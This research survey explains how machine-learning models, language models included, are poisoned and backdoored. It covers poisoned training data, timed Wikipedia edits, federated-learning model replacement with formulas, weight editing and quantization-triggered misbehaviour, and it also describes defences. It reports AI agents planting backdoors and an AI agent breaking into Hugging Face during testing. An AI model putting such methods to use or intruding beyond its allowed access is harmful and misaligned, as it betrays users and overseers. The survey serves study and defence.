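Instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to do many tasks described in words, lets a backdoor spread from one task to others. Wan, Wallace and colleagues studied this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). According to Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough in that study to make T5, a language model from Google, treat chosen words and phrases as negative, even in tasks that weren't in the training data.

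Rando and Tramèr attacked a later stage of training in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). At this stage, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker is one of the people comparing answers, and submits harmful requests that contain a secret trigger, marking the harmful answer as better. The aim is a language model that normally refuses harmful requests but complies with any that include the trigger.

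Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the language model itself required poisoning close to 5 percent of the comparisons, which would be 5,000 in a collection of 100,000, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Human feedback was therefore much harder to poison than instruction tuning, probably in part because the poisoned comparisons affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

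### Cases that test the definition

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most inputs. It resembles a backdoor trigger because the model behaves normally without it, but it requires no tampering with the model's training. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls such a pattern a "ghost" backdoor and points out two differences. An attacker can choose any trigger for a backdoor but has to compute a universal perturbation from the model. Backdoors also usually work more reliably, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

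Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the same comparison to question the value of pixel-pattern backdoors. An attacker who can edit the input may be able to fool an unmodified model, so tampering with training as well adds work for a similar result. This objection is weaker when the trigger is an everyday object, and it doesn't apply to semantic triggers, which work on inputs the attacker hasn't changed.

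Researchers don't use the term "backdoor" consistently. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes weaknesses that arise without any attack as "natural backdoors". If the term includes these, readers can't infer from it that somebody tampered with the model.

A backdoor is hard to distinguish from a harmful correlation that a model learned from unpoisoned data. Suppose nearly all the photographs with striped walls in a training set happen to show birds. The network might then label a car in front of such a wall "bird", as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoored network did. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The two differ in how the examples got into the training set, and the trained network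 may contain no record of that.

A network's owner can watermark it by deliberately training in a hidden behaviour, which uses the same mechanism as a backdoor but isn't an attack. In 2018 Adi, Baum and colleagues proposed that a company could train its network to give preselected labels to a secret set of abstract images. If a competitor stole the network, the company could prove ownership by showing that the stolen network gave those labels. Whether a watermark is harmful depends on what the hidden behaviour is and who knows about it. Odd labels for a few abstract images do little damage, but a watermark that changed the label of any image with a certain pattern would give anyone who discovered the pattern a working backdoor.

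## How much training data an attacker needs and how it gets in

Until recently, there was a reassuring argument that large language models become harder to poison as they grow. An attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and developers train larger models on more data, roughly 20 tokens per parameter if they want to use their computing power efficiently. The amount of poison needed would therefore grow with the model until no attacker could supply it. If the attacker needed 0.1 percent of the data, poisoning a model with 600 million parameters would take 12 million tokens, and poisoning one with 13 billion would take 260 million, about as much text as 2,000 novels.

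Training sets do grow in this way. The argument also assumes that attackers can't get much material into the data and that the percentage is what matters. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### Buying expired web addresses

Most earlier papers assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would do this in practice.

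To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, publishers release many large image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. The pictures at those addresses can change even though the list doesn't. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who then downloads the collection gets the attacker's pictures with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different data.

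In 2022 they checked which domains had expired and were for sale. The table shows some of the results.

| Collection | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
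| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. New collections were vulnerable too. Some of the domains in COYO-700M had already expired when it was released, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

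The download figures come from domains that the researchers bought. They logged the requests and counted a download only when one computer requested at least 90 percent of the addresses they controlled. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but their server returned an error message each time.

They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 images with the word in their captions, hosted on domains that could be bought. They replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged. Each set of 1,000 was 0.00025 percent of the collection. A model trained on the altered data gave the picture the wrong label in 60 percent of cases. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in 90 percent of cases.

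### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Editors usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. But developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article said when it was copied.

An attacker can predict when the snapshot software will copy a given Wikipedia article. The software copies English Wikipedia twice a month, in a fixed order at a steady speed. If it copied an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will reach the same article about five hours into the next one. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, publishes the start times. Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about 30 minutes, and found that about 32 percent of reversions take more than an hour. Allowing for edits made after the article is copied and edits reverted before then, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent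 of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent, and the highest was 25.3 percent.

The researchers made no edits, so these are estimates. The estimates don't include the effect of bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would probably stop anyone from altering hundreds of thousands of articles. These restrictions are much less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs to alter only a few hundred.

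### What maintainers changed

Publishers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the file does. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. Six collections, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added the check as an option to the most popular download program.

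The check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. LAION-400M's maintainers made checking optional, since many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more collections came out without hashes after the paper first appeared.

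For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day to include trusted moderators' corrections. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90 percent of malicious edits, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute wait. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new flaw because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset released in the past decade. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions, they found one domain that had changed both its owner and its pictures, but it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

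Neither defence protects a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted earlier version to compare with. An attacker may not need to control a whole page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies text injected into web content, and notes that developers' filters assess whole documents and aren't designed to find text inserted into them. Injected text that made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens could shift a model's preferences, even after the researchers removed the labels that made the text look like a chat.

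### Poisoning by percentage

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison language models during pretraining and check whether the effect survived post-training. They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 percent were poison. They then post-trained the models as chatbots. They tried four attacks:

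- **Gibberish.** A trigger makes the model produce nonsense. This worked on up to 100 percent of prompts, and without the trigger the model behaved normally.
- **Prompt theft.** A trigger makes the model repeat the text it has received, which may include private instructions. Models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than unpoisoned models did under a handwritten attack.
- **Changed beliefs.** The model prefers one product to another or gets a particular fact wrong. This attack has no trigger and affects every user who asks. The poisoned models consistently leaned towards the attacker's choice.
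- **Jailbreak.** A trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

The researchers argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1 percent of the training data. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 percent of the data for OLMo, the open model whose design they used, so an attacker who could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia would control nearly 0.3 percent of the total. They also tried smaller amounts for the gibberish attack, which still worked at 0.001 percent.

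This result greatly lowered the estimated percentage of poisoned data an attacker needs, but it didn't show whether the percentage or the absolute amount matters. Every model had trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent always meant a million tokens. Telling the two apart required varying the amount of clean data.

### 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, inserted at random points in training, and ran each test three times, for a total of 72 models.

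The backdoor was Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 test passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

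perplexity = e^(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if every token has a probability of 1/500, it is 500. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated.

At every model size, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training set of 12 billion tokens, but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column below shows how many documents would have been needed if the smallest model's percentage had applied to every model.

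| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

In the experiment, the minimum was somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, so it could still rise with the size of the model. But any increase was by less than a factor of 2.5 while the clean data grew almost 22-fold, so the minimum was far from a fixed percentage of the training data.

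Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean data. The trigger's rarity probably also helps, as it did with the email filter. Adding clean documents that don't contain the trigger phrase does little to change how a model responds to it.

A second set of experiments used the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, partway through its training and continued training it on data that was 0.1 to 5 percent poisoned. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The percentage of poison and the amount of earlier clean data made little difference. Copies of the model taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of training all learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches.

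### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

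For the Llama experiments, they fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, keeping the same success rate takes only three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so this one shouldn't be stretched to much larger datasets.

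Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed their effect.

An attacker needs fewer poisoned examples for fine-tuning than for pretraining, but they are harder to insert. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which tests whether pretraining poison can affect an agent's actions, notes that ordinary web users have no access to the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get a job with a contractor that supplies the data, though they say few people have studied how feasible this is.

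### How long the backdoor lasts

A backdoor planted early in pretraining has to survive all the training that follows. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to show a pattern. The success rate of the backdoor in the fine-tuned Llama model fell to nearly zero after further training on about 100,000 clean examples.

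They also simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples were enough to bring the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent. But the training targeted the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced. Real safety training similarly targets harmful answers, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor disappeared. The gibberish backdoor survived, possibly because developers have no reason to train a model against bursts of gibberish.

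Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. They also studied only simple behaviours, and a more complex one, such as making an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation, might need more poisoned data.

They conclude that larger models are easier to poison, because a bigger dataset offers more places to insert the same few documents. This is plausible, but their figure of 250 is for documents that reach the training set, not pages an attacker puts online. If a developer keeps one in twenty of the pages it collects, an attacker needs about 5,000 pages to get 250 through. Filters can remove more of the attacker's pages. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters might catch random gibberish but would miss most of the prompt-theft and changed-belief documents, which are written in ordinary English.

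### Three reported attacks

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. But they list three cases where it happened, all involving systems that kept learning after release.

The Gmail case fits the definition of data poisoning best. Attackers sent millions of emails in several campaigns, trying to change what the spam filter learned so that later malicious emails would get through. In 2008, Mason had not yet seen spammers use this kind of attack. The NIST account gives no measure of how well the campaigns worked.

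The second case involved VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one family of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The service then misclassified that family. This is also data poisoning, because the system was continuously updated from the samples it received.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is harder to classify. Microsoft took it down after users had influenced what it said for less than 24 hours. NIST counts this as poisoning because Tay updated itself from its conversations. That label is right if the updates changed Tay's parameters. But if Tay only stored or repeated what users wrote, the case is closer to prompt injection, because users changed its inputs rather than what it had learned.

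None of the three cases involved pretraining a large language model. They show that attackers will try poisoning when a system learns directly from what strangers send it, but they provide little evidence about a model that a developer trains on a filtered dataset and then freezes.

### Feeding corrupted text to crawlers

In 2026 several groups openly tried to poison language models through the web. Poison Fountain, which began in January, asks website owners to hide links to corrupted material where AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) will find them. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the material includes code with logic errors, and that the organisers want to damage AI systems because they consider them a threat to humanity. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the project generates new text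 for every request, so developers can't simply block a fixed file.

Other programs mainly waste a crawler's time. Iocaine sends it strings of words, with links that lead only to more pages like it, so the crawler may never run out of new addresses to visit. This becomes data poisoning only if a developer trains on the text.

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these projects has changed a trained model. As *Anti-AI in the Wild* explains, companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or keep. Landymore notes that it is also unclear how many websites will take part and how easily companies can filter out the material.

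The effects people have observed came through search. A Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to repeat had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in June, DuckDuckGo's AI answers included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies, partly because of the group's posts. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a false article about his own talent for eating hot dogs and found chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. That is much too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked up the page when someone asked. Their parameters would then be unchanged, and the false answers would stop once the page disappeared from the search results.

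Russian propaganda sites provide evidence of both routes. The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels, and has published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). An audit described in DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* found some of this content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, and found signs that language models had ingested it. This shows that the material can reach a training set, but not how much it changes a model's answers.

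The effect through search is easier to measure. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news had hardly covered. When the models searched for information, they found little besides Kremlin-aligned sites, and each model repeated false or contested claims from those sites in about 70% of its 128 counted answers.

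The figure of 250 documents applies to a backdoor whose trigger is absent from clean data, so it doesn't show how much text Poison Fountain's organisers need. A model that trains on faulty code also trains on all the correct code in the training set, so the proportion of poisoned data may well matter, as it did for Nightshade.

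## Model poisoning: tampering with parameters, updates or files

Poisoned data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters directly, or tampers with the training updates, code or files that produce or store them. In the email filter from the first section, a data poisoner had to supply enough mislabelled messages to push the rare word's weight below −2.5. Someone who can edit the filter's file can change that weight to −6. The two filters may behave identically, but the edited filter's training data contains no trace of the attack.

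A model file can also contain ordinary malware, which is separate from anything the model has learned. Some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a user opens the file, and this code can steal passwords. A virus scanner may find such code, but it cannot detect a learned backdoor, which consists only of numbers.

BadNets counts as both data poisoning and model poisoning, because the trainer poisoned the data but the customer received only the finished model.

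### Averaging updates from many participants

Federated learning lets outsiders submit changes to a model's parameters. A company that wants to train a phone keyboard to predict words, for example, can leave people's messages on their phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's messages and returns only the change in the parameters. The server combines the changes using

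G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G),

where G is the shared model, Lᵢ is participant i's version of it, n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate set by the server. The sum covers the participants chosen for that round.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied a similar arrangement, in which a company splits one training run among many computers and some of them may send false results. They proved that a single hostile computer can control any weighted sum of the updates. If the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ and the attacker wants the result to be U, the attacker sends

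Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Suppose four honest computers report slopes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for a parameter, and an attacker wants the average of all five reports to be −2. The five reports must then total −10. The honest ones total 4.4, so the attacker sends −14.4, and the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The attacker must know what the others sent to calculate this, which Blanchard and colleagues assume as a worst case.

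### Choosing one update with Krum

The server could instead pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this works against one hostile computer but not against two. One sends an extreme update that drags the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends that average. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks it.

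The Krum rule ignores updates that are far from the others. If at most f of the n computers are hostile, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score. With five computers and one attacker, only the two nearest neighbours count.

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.13 |
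| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.41 |
| −14.4 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 468 |

Krum picks 1.0, and the attacker's update has no effect.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum converges if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest updates are independent samples from one distribution that stay close to the true gradient. The closeness condition is strict. With 100 computers, 10 of them hostile, their formula requires the typical honest update to miss the true gradient by less than about 5 percent of the gradient's length. Each computer can reduce its error by averaging over more examples, but the gradient shrinks as training nears its end, so the permitted error shrinks too.

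*Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack on Krum that avoids extreme values. All the hostile computers send the same update, a small step in the opposite direction to the honest average. The distance between identical updates is zero, which gives them low scores. If there are only three more honest computers than hostile ones, each hostile update has two honest neighbours that add to its score, while nearly all of an honest update's neighbours add to its score. The proof assumes the attacker knows every honest update. If the hostile update is as large as the honest average, the proof also requires at least 21 honest computers and therefore at least 18 hostile ones, so the attacker must control almost half of the total.

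Taking the median can fail too. In an example from the same paper, the honest updates are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, although the average of the honest updates is +0.1.

### Replacing the shared model

Krum's guarantee concerns whether training makes progress, but a backdoor attacker also wants training to succeed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whose green-car backdoor appeared earlier, wanted a model that stayed accurate on everything except the chosen inputs. Their image experiment had 100 participants, with ten taking part in each round, and η was 1. If the attacker trains a backdoored model and submits it normally, the server multiplies the change by 1/100 and the backdoor almost disappears.

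To replace the shared model G with a backdoored model X, the attacker submits

L = (n/η)(X − G) + G.

The scaling factor n/η is 100 here. If a parameter is 2 in the shared model and 3 in the backdoored one, the attacker submits 102. The server subtracts 2, divides by 100 and adds the result to 2, giving 3. The other nine participants also change the parameter, but late in training their changes are small and largely cancel out. If those changes add up to 0.2, the parameter ends at 3.002. The attacker doesn't need to know the other updates in advance, or even the exact scaling factor. They can raise the factor round by round and watch the effect, and a factor below 100 still produces a fairly effective backdoor.

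A single submission in one round produced the near-perfect success rate reported earlier, without reducing accuracy on the main task. In the image model, the backdoor weakened over the next few rounds and then partly recovered. The researchers also made a word predictor complete particular sentences with a word they had chosen. Rare sentences made the most durable triggers, because each participant updates the numbers only for words that occur in their own messages. Even a common phrase, which made a poor trigger, lasted more than 20 rounds.

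An attacker who controls several participants gets more chances to take part. In the image task, controlling 1 percent of the participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20 percent. In the word task, 8 participants out of about 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50 percent. The paper gives two figures for how many participants a data poisoner would need: 400 in its introduction and about 2,000 (2.5 percent) in its results.

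To protect participants' privacy, many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. The server therefore can't inspect individual updates, even one 100 times the normal size, which should otherwise be easy to notice. Krum can't work under this restriction because it has to compare individual updates.

Even without secure aggregation, an attacker who knows the server's test can add a term to the training loss that penalizes updates that look unusual. If the server checks only the size of an update, the attacker scales it up to the largest size allowed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* lists later versions that also limit the variance of the update or divide the attack among several participants. Krum helped Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack because it adopts a single update in full, so an attacker whose update looks typical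 no longer has to outweigh the other participants' updates.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues published a related attack a few months after the first draft of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper. They also enlarged a hostile participant's update, to get chosen images misclassified. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who had an interest in favoring their own attack, objected that this attacker has to take part in every round to keep the error in place, and that the method didn't work on large networks.

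### Would it work on a real network of phones?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that federated learning is much harder to poison in practice. Real systems may have millions or billions of devices, of which at most a few thousand take part in each round. To alter updates, an attacker has to take over the training software on each device, which is harder than feeding it bad data. The researchers therefore assumed that an attacker could alter the updates of at most 0.01 percent of devices, or poison the data on at most 0.1 percent. Under these assumptions, simple defences kept the damage small. One of them, norm bounding, shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size.

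This is a strong reply to papers in which a fifth of the participants are hostile. But its experiments covered attacks that lower overall accuracy, so they don't settle whether backdoors are practical. The word-prediction attack also used only 8 hostile participants, 0.01 percent of the total. In a network of a billion phones, however, that percentage would be 100,000 phones, and norm bounding would prevent the hundredfold scaling. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) similarly calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice. The threat looks more serious when there are few participants, as when a dozen hospitals train a model together, because one dishonest member is a large share of the total.

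### Tampering with finished models

Most developers start from a model that someone else has trained. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result, and no updates from honest participants dilute the change.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that the attacker doesn't need the original training data. They chose a few neurons inside the network and computed a small pattern, the trigger, that activated them strongly. To make substitute training images, they adjusted an image for each label until the network confidently gave it that label. They then retrained part of the network on these images, with and without the trigger, so that activating the chosen neurons produced the attacker's label while other answers stayed the same.

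A buyer who retrains the model may erase such a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, prepared language models to withstand this. Let L_P be the loss on poisoned examples and L_F the loss on the task that the victim will train for. The attacker minimises

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_F(θ)).

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, and a training step that improves performance on the victim's task damages the backdoor. With gradients of (1, 2) and (−3, 1), for example, the product is −1 and the penalty is λ. The attacker looks for parameters where this conflict doesn't arise. Kurita and colleagues also chose rare words as triggers and gave them embeddings similar to those of words associated with the target label. The victim's data rarely contains these words, so further training hardly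 changes their embeddings. However, the attacker needs the victim's dataset or a similar one.

PoisonGPT, a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security in 2023, changed a single fact. The company altered GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named the wrong person as the first to walk on the Moon. It used a published editing method that treats part of the network as a lookup table. If k is the list of numbers that represents the subject of a question, and the matrix W turns it into an output, then a simplified version of the edit is

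W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

where v is the output that leads to the new answer. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, while an input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. The method requires no retraining, and the company reported that the edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by 0.1 percent.

Mithril uploaded the model under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. This was a company's demonstration, not a criminal attack, though AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites it as a case that happened "in the wild". Anyone who asked the question got the false answer, so the tampering wasn't a backdoor.

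Later demonstrations needed little time or money. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a language model trained to act as if its instructions contained a passage that the user never wrote. Used as a phishing detector, it classified every email from its creator's domain as safe. The training took 30 minutes on one graphics processor and fewer than 100 examples. The creator kept the original model's structure so that BadSeek would need no unusual software to run.

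AI agents can now make the edits themselves. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an experiment called TrojanMaxxing by researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities. The researchers told two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, what a backdoor should do. The agents examined the parameters of five open models that read images and text, decided which to change and designed a trigger too faint to see. They changed as little as 0.0003 percent of the parameters. Each backdoor cost under $30, and success rates reached up to 100 percent. The attacker no longer needs training data or much expertise. However, the targets were small models, with around half a billion to four billion parameters.

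### Models that turn harmful when compressed

A developer can test a downloaded model, find nothing wrong and then activate hidden harmful behaviour by compressing it. Many people quantise a model before running it, rounding its parameters to fewer possible values so that it fits on a cheaper computer.

Suppose the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.5. A parameter of 0.3 becomes 0.5, as does any value between 0.25 and 0.75. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They first trained a model to misbehave and worked out how far each parameter could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model. Whenever a parameter left its range, they moved it back to the nearest limit, as PGD does with pixels. The uploaded model behaved well, but rounding it brought back the bad behaviour.

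Their examples included a model that wrote insecure code only after compression and one that inserted a chosen brand name into its answers. The attacker has to predict how users will compress the model, but a few methods are very popular. The first experiments covered methods in which the rounded values depend only on the parameters. In 2025 the same group extended the attack to GGUF, a file format widely used to run models on personal computers. Users are more likely to notice the problem if they test the compressed version before using it. Adding a little random noise to the parameters before rounding can also push some of them out of the attacker's ranges.

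### Unsafe files and public hubs

For years, many developers saved models with pickle, a standard Python format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to almost any function on the computer. Opening a malicious file can therefore give an attacker control before the model processes any input. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the parameters and a description of their layout. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, has also restricted by default what a model file can run since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

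Malicious files have appeared on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models there. The risk to users depends less on that share, which is under 0.04 percent, than on how many people download the files. Scanning helps, but attackers adapt to it. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the site's scanner had not flagged. Their files were broken and produced an error on loading, but the malicious code ran before the error occurred.

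Safer file formats stop this kind of malware but do nothing about learned behaviour. PoisonGPT would give the same false answer if its weights were stored in a safetensors file. Trend Micro similarly points out that code scanners and lists of software components weren't designed to find behaviour that a model has learned.

Someone could also break into the hub itself. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI revealed on July 21 that the agent was its own. The company had been testing an unreleased model on the ExploitGym benchmark. An intruder able to overwrite stored models could replace a genuine one, and users would then download the altered version from the correct account.

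### An open model poisoned for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, tested how cheaply one person could poison an open-weight model. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test, based on Paxton-Fear's posts. It took about an hour and cost less than $100.

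Paxton-Fear first made a harmless change by training a model to write code in a different style. The model kept using the new style even when explicitly told to return to the old one. Paxton-Fear then trained it on ten examples of code with a security flaw. Afterwards, it regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer, including for kinds of request and subject areas the examples hadn't covered. Larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

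Antipov calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger. If the model writes the flaw into ordinary code, a buyer who reviews that code has a fair chance of finding it, but wouldn't if the flaw appeared only for one company's projects. The account also gives no success rate, so the test is better evidence of the attack's low cost than of its reliability. The low cost is believable because Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even among many clean ones, and someone who controls the whole training run doesn't have to include any clean data.

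The attacker still has to get people to use the altered model, for example by imitating a trusted publisher or offering a version that seems better at some task. The model can do more harm if it runs inside an agent. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents act against their users.

### What signatures and records prove

A user can check that a model file hasn't changed by comparing its cryptographic hash with one the developer has published. Changing even one parameter gives a different hash, so this check would catch the TrojanMaxxing edits. If the hash is on the same page as the file, though, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. Developers can prevent this by signing the hash with a private key. A valid signature shows that someone with that key signed the hash of this exact file.

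Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, goes further and recommends signed provenance records that state how a developer trained a model and on what data, with a hash at each stage. He is particularly concerned that an attacker could get into a company's servers and swap the real model for a poisoned one. Protecting the training data can't prevent that, but regularly comparing the running model with a reference hash can reveal it.

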